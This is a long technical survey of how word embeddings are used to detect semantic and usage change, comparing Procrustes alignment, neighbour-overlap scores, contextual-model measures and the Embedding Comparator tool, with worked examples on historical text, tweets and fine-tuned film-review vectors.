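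Nouns and verbs also differ in ways unrelated to why they change. A verb's nearest neighbours may include its own inflected forms, such as *promised* and *promises*, which would keep its neighbourhood stable. This can't fully explain the result, which also held for the COHA version that merges such forms. Another possible explanation is the variety of contexts in which a word appears. The earlier paper linked greater variety to faster change, but the noun and verb regressions didn't control for it.

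The choice of text also seems to matter. *Characterizing Linguistic Shifts in Croatian News via Diachronic Word Embeddings* (2025) measured change by aligned cosine distance, which should favour verbs if the 2016 pattern were general, but it found no substantial shifts among verbs or adjectives and so concentrated on nouns. The news came from a period that included Croatia's entry into the European Union and the COVID-19 pandemic, so it probably contains many cultural shifts and little slow drift.

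The regressions show that the two measures respond differently to nouns and verbs. A high score on one measure and a low score on the other is a reason to read the sentences a word occurs in, but it doesn't identify why the word changed. A better test would have linguists classify a large set of changed words by cause before anyone computed a score.

### Change scores when no meaning has changed

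A more basic objection applies to the scores themselves. Two samples of text from the same year contain different sentences, so a word's vectors will differ between them even though its meaning is the same. Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, work out how large this effect is. For two vectors x and y of length 1,

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2(x · y) = 2(1 − cos(x, y))

If x and y are independent samples from the same distribution, the expected value of the left side is twice the sum of the variances of the coordinates. Therefore

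expected cosine distance = Σᵢ Var(xᵢ)

Even when a word's meaning hasn't changed, the expected distance between its vectors is above zero unless the vectors don't vary. With 300 coordinates that each have a variance of 0.0003, the expected distance is 0.09. Vectors for rare words usually vary more because they are learned from fewer sentences.

The first Hamilton paper proposed a "law of conformity", according to which frequent words change more slowly, but sampling noise alone could produce the same pattern. To test this, Dubossarsky and colleagues took 10 million five-word sequences per year from English fiction in Google Books for 1900 to 1999, and built two control collections in which meanings could not change. They made one by shuffling the sequences across decades, so that every "decade" contained the same mix of old and new text, and the other by drawing 30 random samples from 1999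 alone.

Average change was lower in the shuffled text than in the real text, so the real scores do contain some historical signal. But it was still well above zero, and the correlation between a word's frequency and its change was almost identical: −0.748 in the real text and −0.747 in the shuffled text. The researchers also repeated the regressions behind the law of conformity and two other proposed laws. One says that words with many senses change faster, and the other that typical members of a category, such as *robin* among birds, change more slowly. These are the shares of variance that each regression explained:

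| Predictors of change | Real decades | Shuffled decades |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 67% | 56% |
| Frequency and number of senses | 68% | 60% |
| Frequency and typicality | 65% | 60% |
| Frequency, with uncompressed vectors | 8% | 0% |

Frequency and typicality each still had a small effect of their own. The number of senses added almost nothing, because it is closely tied to frequency. Judging by the last row, much of the cause was compression by singular value decomposition. The vectors in the other rows had been compressed this way to 300 dimensions, which distorted rare words more than common ones. In the samples from 1999, the correlation between frequency and apparent change was −0.295 before compression and −0.793 after it.

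HistWords offers compressed vectors of this type, but the noun and verb study used word2vec. Hamilton and colleagues had argued that their word2vec vectors avoid the frequency problem because training for each decade starts from the previous decade's vectors. They noted that this might create the opposite bias, since a frequent word gets more updates that move it away from its starting point. There is some evidence for each concern. Dubossarsky and colleagues report similar results for word2vec in the 1999 samples, although those models may not have started from one another's vectors. Schlechtweg, Hätty and colleagues (2019), in *A Wind of Change*, tested the method of starting from earlier vectors, without later alignment, and found almost no correlation between its scores and human judgements of change. They suspect that word frequency was driving the scores.

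*Outta Control* did not test the difference between nouns and verbs. The regressions that found this difference controlled for word frequency, but two equally frequent words can still differ in how much their vectors vary from sample to sample. Running the same regressions on shuffled decades would show how much of the difference is noise. If verbs still scored higher on the global measure, linguistic drift could not explain all of the difference in the real text.

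### Alignment noise and human judgements

Alignment also adds noise, which Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019) avoided in *Time-Out* by training a single space on all decades together. They gave each target word a separate label per decade, so that *computer* in 1920s text became *computer₁₉₂₀*, and left the surrounding context words unlabelled. They estimated real change as the average distance in the genuine text minus the average distance in shuffled text. For word2vec, the estimate was 0.059 with labelled words and 0.033 with aligned spaces. For simple count vectors, which need no rotation, labelling raised the estimate by only 0.005, so most of the improvement for word2vec probably came from avoiding alignment.

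The global measure nevertheless agrees better with human judgments. Schlechtweg and colleagues used 22 German words that annotators had ranked by how much their use differed between 1750–1799 and 1850–1899. With aligned word2vec spaces, the global measure's average rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.723, and the local measure's was 0.620. The local measure may be more useful for yes-or-no decisions. *IMS at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (2020), a contest entry, used it with 25 neighbours to decide whether words had changed, because it had done better than cosine distance at that task. The entry used cosine distance to rank the words.

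Agreement with human rankings can also be misleading. When Schlechtweg and colleagues shuffled the target words' sentences between the two historical periods, one model's correlation with the human ranking fell from 0.816 to 0.180, as it should. For a second set of 22 words, compared between general German and cooking recipes, shuffling lowered the correlation only from 0.767 to 0.763. They suspect that frequency was partly responsible, because words that were more common in the recipes tended to rank lower for change (a correlation of −0.51). Equalising the frequencies in addition to shuffling lowered the model's correlation only to 0.576.

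### Detecting change in 2025 and 2026

Most recent methods use contextual models such as BERT, which give a word a separate vector for each occurrence. Each period then supplies a cloud of vectors for the word, and because one model produces both clouds, no alignment is necessary. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, compare the two standard measures with two new ones:

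- Average pairwise distance (APD) is the mean cosine distance over all pairs of one earlier and one later occurrence.
- Prototype distance (PRT) is the cosine distance between the average vectors of the two periods.
- Average minimum distance (AMD) finds each occurrence's nearest neighbour in the other period and averages these distances in both directions.
- Symmetric average minimum distance (SAMD) does the same but lets each occurrence serve as a match only once.

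A hypothetical word with two senses shows how much the choice matters. All occurrences of one sense have the same vector, and the vectors of the two senses are at right angles. In the earlier period, each sense accounts for half of the occurrences.

| Later period | APD | PRT | AMD | SAMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still half and half | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% first sense, 10% second | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.40 |
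| First sense only | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

APD can't distinguish the three cases, because any later occurrence differs in sense from exactly half of the earlier ones. AMD detects the loss of a sense but not its decline, since even a rare sense still provides a match. Real occurrences are much less tidy, and APD has usually ranked near the top on standard tests. Goworek and Dubossarsky compared measures across seven languages using XL-LEXEME, a model trained to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. SAMD gave the best result, an average correlation of 0.694 with human rankings, after they reduced the number of dimensions. PRT reached 0.643 and APD 0.635 on the full vectors.

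These measures therefore still use nearest neighbours, but the neighbours are other occurrences of the same word. Researchers also still compare neighbouring words, as in the older measures, mainly in historical studies. *A Computational Approach to Measuring Semantic Change in Sanskrit Literature* (2026) applies both of the 2016 measures, again with 25 neighbours, to 1,345 words found in all four of its periods. *AETAS* (2025), a study of legal history, combines aligned cosine distance with the Jaccard similarity of neighbour lists. *DHPLT* (Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova, 2026) supplies ready-made vectors for web text in 41 languages, both one per word and one per occurrence.

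For four of the seven languages, the tests behind these rankings come from SemEval-2020 Task 1, a contest that Phan-Tat and colleagues criticise for scanning errors, wrongly tagged words and short word lists. In its German list, *Seminar* ranks 39th of 48 words for change, although they found strong evidence that the word had shifted from meaning a university department to meaning a course.

Searching a whole vocabulary for changed words, as a historian would, is harder. Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild*, had annotators check the 15 highest-scoring words from several methods, excluding proper names. With BERT and prototype distance, 14 of the 15 had changed in the contest's English text, which covers the 19th and 20th centuries. In posts written only a few years apart on a Reddit forum about Liverpool Football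 Club, 3 of 15 had. Comparing each word only with others of similar frequency raised that to 6. A permutation test, which shuffles a word's occurrences between the periods and keeps the word only if its real score stands out, raised it to 8. But on the contest text, the same test lowered the count from 14 to 11.

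## Word embeddings trained on tweets from different groups

People who write at the same time can also use a word differently. A footballer who tweets about an *assist* probably means a pass that led to a goal, while a politician probably means help. To find such words, a researcher can train a separate embedding space on each group's text and rank the shared vocabulary by how differently the groups use each word, as historical linguists do with text from different decades.

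In *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*, Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2020) used this task to compare neighbour overlap with the usual method, Procrustes alignment followed by cosine distance. They call the change one of usage rather than meaning, because a word can have the same senses in both groups and differ only in which one dominates. The output is a list of candidate words for a person to check.

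### The tweets

| Split | Texts compared | Millions of words |
|---|---|---|
| Age | authors born 1990–2009; born 1950–1969 | 58; 116 |
| Gender | men; women | 293; 126 |
| Occupation, in three pairs | creators; sportspeople; performers | 87; 132; 126 |
| Day of the week | Tuesday and Wednesday; Saturday and Sunday | 142; 114 |
| Year, in Hebrew | 2014; 2018 | 42; 155 |
| Year, in French | 2014; 2018 | 867; about 1,000 |

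The tweets in the first three rows come from a collection of celebrities' accounts, so the "young" group includes only young celebrities. The day-of-week tweets all date from November 2009. A ninth comparison uses the HistWords spaces for English fiction in 1900 and 1990. Together, the nine comparisons cover far more varied material than earlier work on the problem.

For each pair of tweet collections, the researchers trained word2vec separately on the two texts and scored every shared word w by

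score(w) = −|N₁(w) ∩ N₂(w)|

where N₁(w) and N₂(w) are the word's 1,000 nearest neighbours in the two spaces. A word that keeps 40 of its neighbours scores −40 and ranks above one that keeps 400. Dividing the count by 1,000 gives the neighbour overlap. Apart from k, the only settings are frequency limits. The researchers dropped the 200 most common words of each text, a standard list of words like *the*, the rarest fifth of the vocabulary and anything with fewer than 200 occurrences. Names stayed in.

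These words all made the top ten for their split:

| Word | Some neighbours in one text | Some neighbours in the other |
|---|---|---|
| dam | *damm*, *mane*, *huh* (younger) | *river*, *reservoir*, *drainage* (older) |
| assist | *points*, *shutout*, *scored* (younger) | *coordinate*, *contact*, *deploy* (older) |
| clutch | *walkoff*, *layup*, *game-winning* (men) | *handbag*, *gown*, *sequin* (women) |
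| ia | *ya*, *yavait* (French, 2014) | *intelligence*, *artificielle*, *chatbots* (French, 2018) |
| trick | *sneaky*, *stunt*, *sudoku* (weekday) | *treaters*, *treats*, *kids* (weekend) |

Most of these words are easy to interpret from their nearest neighbours. Younger celebrities use *dam* to mean "damn", while older ones use it to mean a barrier across a river. The French *ia* was a casual spelling of "il y a" (there is) in 2014 and the abbreviation for artificial intelligence in 2018. For both *dam* and *clutch*, the two groups' lists of 50 nearest neighbours had no words in common. The sporting sense of succeeding under pressure fits the men's *clutch* better than "grasping", the meaning Gonen and colleagues give, because its neighbours include the baseball term *walkoff* and the basketball term *layup*.

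The causes of the differences are less clear. The younger group's neighbours for *assist* are about scoring, and the older group's neighbours for *rep* include *congresswoman* and *comptroller*. The age split therefore seems to compare athletes with politicians to some extent, and the difference in *assist* may reflect occupation more than age. *Trick* is on the weekday list because of a single date, Sunday 1 November 2009, which was the day after Halloween.

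The comparison of 1900 with 1990 has a similar problem. The top ten includes *gay*, *major* and *check*, and the top 100 includes all but one of the real changes that Hamilton and colleagues identified in their own top ten. But the top ten also includes *press*, *oxford*, *cambridge*, *new*, *1* and *2*. The 1990 neighbours of *press* and *cambridge* include publishers' names, such as *belknap* and *harvester*, which suggests that the method picked up the copyright pages of scanned books. Counting neighbours does not protect against changes in what the texts contain.

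### The case against alignment

Gonen and colleagues make three main objections to alignment. One is that it uses the rotation that brings the two vectors for every word as close together as possible, even when the word's use has changed and its vectors should end up apart. In the five-word example, this shifted the rotation from 90 degrees to 98.

With a real vocabulary, the distortion is probably much smaller. A rotation in 300 dimensions has 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 free parameters. If the two texts share 30,000 words, the fit has to match 9 million coordinates, about 200 for every parameter, so it has little freedom to move a few changed words back into place. The legal-history study *AETAS* tested this by refitting the rotation on only the 1,000 words that had moved least. The new ranking of 19 words correlated at 0.83 with the old one. This check is somewhat circular, because the first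 alignment determined which 1,000 words were used.

The objection is stronger when much of the vocabulary has changed. In *SChME at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, Gruppi, Adalı and Chen (2020) varied the number of words used for the fit and found that it directly affected accuracy. Using many words worked better for languages with little change, but the words had to be chosen more carefully when a language had changed more.

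The gender split illustrates the objection about names. Eight of the top ten words found by alignment were names: *todd*, *bonnie*, *ralph*, *casey*, *stacey*, *gordon*, *lou* and *dana*. The other two, *bra* and *mm*, were the only words in both methods' top tens. Men and women probably tweet about different Todds, which is of little interest to a linguist. Hamilton and colleagues removed proper nouns to avoid this problem, but that also removes names whose use has really changed. For example, the overlap method detected *Harlem*, which meant a neighbourhood in performers' tweets and a basketball team in sportspeople's. In Hebrew, *Kim* went from being a first name in 2014 to meaning the North Korean leader in 2018.

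The last objection is that alignment gives different answers in different runs. To measure this, the researchers trained word2vec twice on each text with different random seeds, ranked the words both times, and compared the top of the two lists. If R₁ and R₂ are the m highest-ranked words in each run, the stability of the ranking is

intersection@m = |R₁ ∩ R₂| / m

A value of 0.7 at m = 100 means that 70 of the 100 most changed words were on the list again after retraining. Overlap was more stable than alignment in every split and at every list length tested, from 10 to 1,000. The minimum word frequency barely affected overlap's stability but did affect alignment's.

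Alignment can give much more consistent results when the words are chosen in advance. Schlechtweg and colleagues ran their best aligned models five times on two sets of about 20 German words. On one set the correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.816 to 0.914, and on the other it was 0.851 every time. Searching a whole vocabulary is harder, because many words have nearly the same score and a small shift can move one into or out of the top 100. Averaging the aligned distances over several runs should reduce this variation, but it requires more training.

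### When a stable ranking is still wrong

A stable list can still contain mistakes, because words whose neighbours vary even between runs on the same text, like *gown* in the example with repeated runs, will rank as changed every time. Gonen and colleagues' frequency limits remove some of these words, but their score has no baseline for detecting the rest.

*Variation and Instability in Dialect-Based Embedding Spaces* (2023) compares embedding spaces for regional varieties of English, using the overlap between spaces from the same region as a baseline. Spaces from the same region overlapped more than spaces from different regions. Between North American English and the other varieties, *daft* and *posh* were among the words with the least overlap, and *justice* was in the middle.

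Dritsa, Thoma and colleagues (2022), in *A Greek Parliament Proceedings Dataset for Computational Linguistics and Political Analysis*, repeated the stability test on other material. They compared speeches from the 1990s with speeches from the 2010s, using ten random seeds and all 45 pairs of runs. Overlap again gave the most stable list and Procrustes alignment did worse. Then they read the 100 highest-ranked words:

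| Method | Examples from the top 100 | What the researchers made of them |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | *simple*, *deny*, *called*, *people* | mostly verbs, hard to explain |
| Procrustes alignment | *red*, *capital*, *Prespa*, *migratory* | bad ("red") loans, capital controls, a treaty over Macedonia's name, refugee arrivals |
| Compass | *haircut*, *psi*, *cook* | debt write-offs, the collapse of Thomas Cook |

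The alignment words match the political history of the period. A filter for proper nouns would have removed one of them, *Prespa*, which is the name of a lake. The neighbours of the verbs on the overlap list were mainly synonyms and other forms of the same verb. Greek verbs have many forms, so a slight difference in which forms speakers preferred could replace many neighbours without any change in meaning. The result also conflicts with the 2016 study of nouns and verbs, in which the neighbour-based measure favoured nouns.

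Compass, the method that Dritsa and colleagues later used, avoids the rotation. It trains one word2vec model on all the text, freezes one of the model's two sets of vectors, and learns the other set separately for each period. Its ranking was nearly as stable as overlap's. When the researchers applied Gonen and colleagues' frequency limits to Compass, the two methods were about equally stable, so the limits may account for part of overlap's advantage in this test. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026), a study of a forum for AI agents, still uses a successor of Compass to measure how the whole community's language drifts. As a cross-check, the study uses contextual vectors, which now perform best on tests of individual words.

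### Agreement with human ratings

Gonen and colleagues also tested both methods on the two sets of German words that Schlechtweg and colleagues had used. Annotators had read pairs of sentences and rated how closely the uses of a word were related. These are the rank correlations with their ratings:

| Comparison | Words | Overlap | Alignment, as rerun by Gonen and colleagues | Alignment, as first published |
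|---|---|---|---|---|
| General German and cooking recipes | 21 | 0.859 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| 1750–1799 and 1850–1899 | 19 | 0.59 | 0.814 | 0.866 |

Overlap scored higher than alignment on the recipes and lower on the historical texts. Gonen and colleagues could not reproduce the published alignment scores, and overlap's lead over the published score on the recipes is only 0.008. With 21 words, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.94 for overlap and from 0.56 to 0.92 for the rerun alignment, so the recipe results are too imprecise to show which method is better. The gap on the historical texts is larger, but the intervals still intersect (0.19 to 0.82 for overlap and 0.57 to 0.93 for alignment).

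The recipes are also the weaker test, because shuffling the target words' sentences between the two texts had barely lowered an aligned model's score.

Gonen and colleagues object that a rank correlation considers only the order of the 20 or so rated words. A method could place all of them at the bottom of the full vocabulary and still get a perfect score. They therefore added a measure that takes account of each word's rank in the whole vocabulary:

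DCG = Σ g(w) / log₂(r(w) + 1)

where g(w) is the human score and r(w) is the word's rank. By this measure the two methods were within 1% of each other on both sets. The objection is fair for a tool meant to search a vocabulary, but the near-tie gives no reason to prefer overlap.

Alignment has done better in larger tests. Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues (2020) describe a contest, *SemEval-2020 Task 1*, in which 33 teams ranked 31 to 48 words in each of four languages. Word2vec spaces with Procrustes alignment produced the best ranking, with an average correlation of 0.527. In *Room to Glo*, a study of tweets, Shoemark, Liza and colleagues (2019) found that over long periods, separately trained and aligned spaces detected change better than a single model trained continuously. They also found that using the whole series of time points worked better than comparing only the first and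 last, as the French and Hebrew splits do.

Schlechtweg and colleagues improved alignment by subtracting the average vector from each space before fitting the rotation, a step that Hamilton and colleagues had left out. This raised the average correlation over many settings from 0.557 to 0.618 on the historical words and from 0.514 to 0.590 on the recipes.

### How many neighbours to count

Most studies of seed noise use ten neighbours, but Gonen and colleagues use 1,000, citing Wendlandt and colleagues for the claim that larger neighbour lists are more stable. In Wendlandt and colleagues' study, however, the average overlap for GloVe barely depended on the number of neighbours. The claim has some support for word2vec, where *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) found the most variation between models within the first 20 neighbours.

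Gonen and colleagues' own test is better evidence for a large k, the number of neighbours. They varied k and measured how many of the 100 most changed words came up again after retraining. The ranking became substantially more stable from about k = 250.

This is compatible with Wendlandt and colleagues' result because one study measured the average share of neighbours that a word keeps, and the other measured how reliably the count ranks words. The second can improve while the first stays the same. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 unchanged words each keep 20% of their neighbours and 100 changed words each keep 5%, with each neighbour kept or lost independently at random.

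| k | Shared neighbours, unchanged words | Shared neighbours, changed words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 0.7 |
| 250 | 50 ± 6.3 | 12.5 ± 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 200 ± 12.6 | 50 ± 6.9 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. In every row, the average overlap is 20% for unchanged words and 5% for changed words. But at k = 10, about 1,070 unchanged words and 60 changed ones have no neighbours in common between the two spaces. These words tie as the most changed, so a list of the "100 most changed words" would be an almost random draw from 1,130, with about five changed words among them. At k = 250, the overlap separates changed words from unchanged ones almost completely, and a larger k adds little. In real text, a word's neighbours do not change independently of one another, so the k at which the gains level off will vary with the text.

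A large k also raises the overlap expected by chance. If 20,000 words are eligible as neighbours, two unrelated lists of 1,000 share 50 words on average, or 5%, compared with 0.05% for lists of ten. Gonen and colleagues advise a smaller k for a small vocabulary. Ten neighbours averaged over several runs may be enough for a single word chosen in advance, because there is no ranking to stabilise.

### What a neighbour count misses

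A word can move a long way and keep its neighbours if they move with it. Gonen and colleagues found that some words that alignment ranked as changed had much the same neighbours in both spaces, so the neighbour lists did not show what had changed.

Whether overlap detects such a move depends on the size of the group. Suppose g words move together, stay one another's nearest neighbours, and lose all their other neighbours. Each of them then has

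overlap = (g − 1) / k, or 1 if the group has more than k words

With k = 1,000, a group of 50 words that shift together would have an overlap of about 0.05 and rank as heavily changed. With k = 10, the same words would have an overlap of 1 and seem stable. A shift in a group of several thousand words would be undetectable at either setting. Gonen and colleagues suspect that this is why overlap ranks so few names highly, since names may shift as a block and each name's neighbours are largely other names. The property that keeps uninteresting names off the list would therefore also hide a real change in a large group of words.

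Overlap also ignores the order of the neighbours and their distances. A word's ten nearest neighbours could swap places with those ranked 500 to 509, and the overlap at k = 1,000 would still be 1. This could happen when a word gains a second sense whose typical neighbours were already among the 1,000. Second-order cosine similarity uses the distances, but in the Greek test its ranking was less stable than overlap's, and its top 100 was almost entirely regions, numbers and months.

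Some researchers combine the two approaches. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of Sinhala texts from different centuries, uses aligned vectors to find words that changed, then compares each word's five nearest neighbours to see how its use shifted. The neighbour lists can explain the change in a word like *dam*, but if a word moved along with its whole group, its lists may be identical, and someone has to read the sentences that contain it.

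## Word embeddings fine-tuned on film reviews

Fine-tuning takes finished word vectors and trains them further on a new task. The words *good* and *bad* show why this can help. They appear in the same kinds of sentences, so word2vec gives them similar vectors, but a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative has to tell them apart. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, trained a program of this kind with two copies of the word2vec vectors. One copy stayed frozen, and training could adjust the other. These were the four nearest neighbours of each word afterwards:

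| Word | Frozen copy | Adjusted copy |
|---|---|---|
| bad | *good*, *terrible*, *horrible*, *lousy* | *terrible*, *horrible*, *lousy*, *stupid* |
| good | *great*, *bad*, *terrific*, *decent* | *nice*, *decent*, *solid*, *terrific* |

After fine-tuning, *good* and *bad* no longer appear in each other's lists of nearest words. Kim showed only a handful of words, so we can't tell from the comparison which other words changed, or how many. Angie Boggust, Brandon Carter and Arvind Satyanarayan built a tool at MIT for finding these words, which they describe in *Embedding Comparator*.

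### What users of embeddings wanted

The three researchers interviewed 13 people who work with embeddings in fields including machine translation, computational biology and the study of literature. Eleven compared spaces by choosing some objects and reading their nearest neighbours, and six complained that the choice was ad hoc. Those who studied language or proteins picked examples they already knew, and feared that they would never find anything unexpected. Those who built models worried that other researchers would accuse them of cherry-picking. The interviewees wanted a systematic way to find the objects that had changed most and least.

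Four of the 13 interviewees distrusted the usual alternatives. One is t-SNE, which flattens hundreds of dimensions into a two-dimensional map. The map depends on random choices and settings, so the same vectors can produce very different maps. One interviewee had given it up, saying, "You can tease apart whatever you want from t-SNE." Another hesitated to use Procrustes alignment again because it only sometimes gave the expected result, and they had no way to know whether the result came from the embeddings or the method.

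The evidence against alignment is weaker. Only three interviewees had used it, and Procrustes alignment always gives the same rotation for the same two spaces. Retraining the embeddings changes both the alignment results and the neighbour lists, although Gonen and colleagues found that rankings based on neighbours changed less.

### A score for every word

The tool gives each object a score called local neighbourhood similarity, which is the Jaccard similarity between the object's nearest-neighbour lists in the two spaces (k = 50 by default). A word that keeps 25 of its 50 neighbours scores 0.33, and one that keeps 10 scores 0.11.

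The screen has two columns of cards, one starting with the objects that are least similar across the two spaces and the other with the most similar. Each card lists the neighbours that the spaces share and those that appear in only one, and plots them in both. A histogram shows the scores of all objects. The screen also maps each space, by default using principal component analysis, which picks the directions in which the vectors vary most and so gives the same picture every time.

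Changing k with the slider can alter the ranking. When the developers compared the HistWords spaces for the 1900s and the 1990s, *que* scored high at k = 12 because it belongs to a small cluster of French words. At k = 100, the high-scoring words included *april* and *tuesday*, which have larger groups of stable neighbours.

### What the film reviews changed

In the main example, a machine learning researcher started with fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia, news and other web text, and used them to train a classifier to label Internet Movie Database reviews as positive or negative. The classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, and it could adjust the word vectors as it learned. After three passes through 25,000 training reviews, it classified 84.7% of the test reviews correctly.

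The researcher then compared the vectors from before and after training for 4,891 of the 5,000 most frequent words in the reviews. Two unrelated lists of 50 neighbours from a vocabulary of this size would share about 0.5 words on average, so the score expected by chance is about 0.005.

Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of *bore* in the fastText space included *bears* and *carry*, because *bore* is also the past tense of *bear*. After fine-tuning, they included *dull* and *waste*. *Redeeming*, which normally describes something that makes up for a fault, became a negative word, probably because reviewers often complain that a film has "no redeeming qualities".

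The number *7* moved closer to positive adjectives, presumably because reviewers give scores out of ten. To test this, the researcher looked up other numbers between 1 and 100. On the map of the fine-tuned space, 2 to 4 were on the negative side and 6 to 9 on the positive side, while 15 and 100 had kept their neighbours. This is the most convincing result of the case study because a ten-point scale predicts both which numbers should move and in which direction.

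*Generous* unexpectedly became more negative after fine-tuning. The researcher searched the training reviews and found phrases such as "2 stars out of a possible 10 and that is being overly generous".

Words with little connection to whether a reviewer liked a film, such as *vietnam*, *europe* and *cinematographer*, didn't change. The developers suggest that *cinematographer* didn't change because it already referred to the film industry. Word frequency could also matter, since rarer words get fewer updates.

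### How a positive word becomes negative

A simpler classifier than the LSTM shows how *generous* could turn negative without changing its meaning. Suppose the classifier averages the vectors of a review's n words, takes the dot product of that average with a weight vector v, and converts the result into a probability p that the review is positive. Let y be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. Standard training then changes the vector x of each word in the review by

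Δx = η (y − p) (c / n) v

where c is the number of times the word occurs in the review and η is the step size. A positive review pushes all its words in the direction of v, and a negative review pushes them the opposite way. The push is small when the classifier is already confident of the right answer.

The formula does not depend on what a word means, so if *generous* occurs mainly in negative reviews, it drifts to the negative side, even if every reviewer used it in its ordinary sense. The pushes roughly cancel for words that are equally common in positive and negative reviews. In an LSTM, the push on a word also depends on the words around it, so its vector can move in more than one direction. The map of the fine-tuned space still showed much the same pattern as the simple model would produce, with *gem* and *finest* on one side, *worst* and *insult* on the other, and *part* and *get*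 in the middle.

A few suitable phrases show that the explanation for *generous* is possible, but not that such phrases are typical. A better check, based on the formula, would be to count how many of the reviews containing *generous* are negative.

*Embedding Comparator* also describes only one round of fine-tuning, so there is no way to tell how many neighbours a word would lose if only the random seed changed. The change in *bore* is probably real, since its new neighbours fit the task so well, but it is much harder to judge a word with a middling score and no obvious explanation. Fine-tuning on the same reviews with shuffled labels would provide another useful baseline, because any neighbours lost in that run would have nothing to do with sentiment.

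### When the neighbours move and the word does not

A low score shows that a word and its neighbours have moved apart, but not which of them moved. In fine-tuning, it can easily be the neighbours, because training adjusts only the vectors of words that occur in the training text. A word that never occurs there keeps its old vector.

*Word Vectors II*, a set of Stanford course notes (Mundra, Peng and colleagues, 2019), illustrates this with *telly*, *TV* and *television*. The three words start close together, but only *telly* and *TV* appear in the training text. Training moves those two and shifts the boundary between the classes, leaving *television*, which has not moved, on the wrong side.

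Adding two more absent words, *radio* and *newspaper*, shows what happens to the neighbour scores. This invented example uses k = 2 and places all vectors in a plane, so a single angle gives each word's direction.

| Word | Angle before | Angle after | Two nearest before | Two nearest after | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| television | 0° | 0° | telly, TV | radio, newspaper | 0 |
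| telly | 5° | 85° | television, TV | TV, newspaper | 0.5 |
| TV | 10° | 90° | telly, television | telly, newspaper | 0.5 |
| radio | 30° | 30° | newspaper, TV | newspaper, television | 0.5 |
| newspaper | 40° | 40° | radio, TV | radio, television | 0.5 |

*Television* has the lowest score although it hasn't moved, so it would top the tool's list of changed words. *Telly* and *TV* have each turned 80 degrees, yet they score no lower than *radio* and *newspaper*, which haven't moved either.

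The model learned nothing about *television* from the reviews, and the score should not be read as evidence that it did. The score is still useful, because the word's relation to the other words has changed.

For fine-tuned vectors, the cosine between a word's old and new vectors helps show whether a low neighbour score comes from a change in the word or in its neighbours. Separately trained spaces have unrelated axes, but fine-tuning starts from the old vectors, so this cosine measures how far the word has turned. In the example, it is 1 for *television* and 0.17 for *telly*. A low neighbour score with a cosine near 1 suggests that the neighbours moved away while the word barely turned. The cosine would also fall if all the trained words turned together, even though their relations to one another would stay the same.

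The film-review comparison covered 4,891 words, all from the reviews' most frequent vocabulary. This avoided the extreme case of comparing all one million fastText vectors, most of which fine-tuning would not have updated.

Words whose vectors are not updated in training can also cause practical problems. Madhyastha, Bansal and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping Unseen Words to Task-Trained Embedding Spaces*, studied a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. They trained a small network on words that had both an old and a new vector, then used it to predict new vectors for words that had only an old one. The parser was trained on newspaper text, and in five kinds of web text, 7 to 11% of the vocabulary was new to it. In sentences with at least one such word, the predicted vectors raised the share of words that the parser attached to the correct part of the sentence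 from 82.1% to 83.2%. Some predictions were wrong, such as the vector for *google*, which led to an error in a sentence that the parser had previously analysed correctly.

Mundra and colleagues advise against retraining word vectors when the training set is small, because too many words would be missing from it and would keep their original vectors.

### A study with 15 participants

To test whether the tool helps people, its developers asked 15 participants with experience of embeddings to compare the HistWords spaces for the 1800s and the 1990s, which need no specialist knowledge, instead of the film-review vectors. Each participant spent half the session with the tool and half in a Jupyter notebook, a document for writing and running code. The notebook came with code for plotting the spaces and listing a word's neighbours. Seven participants, chosen at random, started with the tool, and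 the other eight started with the notebook.

The developers then reviewed the recordings and counted "insights" and "theories". An insight was a participant's remark that some word or type of word was represented similarly or differently in a meaningful way. A theory was a proposed reason for an insight, or a wish to examine the data or models to understand it. These are the averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

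| Measure | Embedding Comparator | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first insight, in minutes and seconds | 1:16 (1:20) | 8:13 (7:54) |
| Insights | 10.7 (6.6) | 4.1 (3.3) |
| Theories | 1.7 (1.6) | 0.3 (0.5) |

All three differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p ≤ 0.004). The notebook recordings suggest a reason for the gap. Nine participants thought of words that might have changed and looked them up one at a time, so they rarely found anything unexpected. One wrote a neighbour-overlap score much like the tool's own, but the code was too slow for more than about 40 words.

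These figures measure how much participants noticed, whether or not they were right, because the developers didn't check the insights against a known list of changes. A tool that presented random noise convincingly might also have produced many insights. A study could test accuracy by planting changes in a space, for example by swapping the vectors of a few words, then counting how many of the planted changes participants found and how many false ones they reported.

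The study also can't separate the benefit of the cards and plots from the benefit of a sorted list. One participant said the most useful thing about the tool was that it put all the words in order. A notebook with every word's score already computed and sorted would have been a stronger baseline and might have closed much of the gap.

### Two related tools

Another tool from the same period shows more than one kind of change. Heimerl, Kralj and colleagues (2019), in *embComp*, give each object four measures. The first is the number of neighbours that two spaces share. The second, spread, takes an object's n nearest neighbours in one space and finds the worst rank that any of them has in the other:

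spread(n, i) = max rank₂(j), over the n nearest neighbours j of object i in space 1

If nine of a word's ten neighbours stay in the top ten, the overlap is 0.9 whether the other falls to 16th place or to 4,000th, but the spread is 16 in the first case and 4,000 in the second. Spread is therefore useful in crowded neighbourhoods, where a small change in distance can cause a large change in rank, as Heimerl and colleagues point out. However, a single stray neighbour determines its value.

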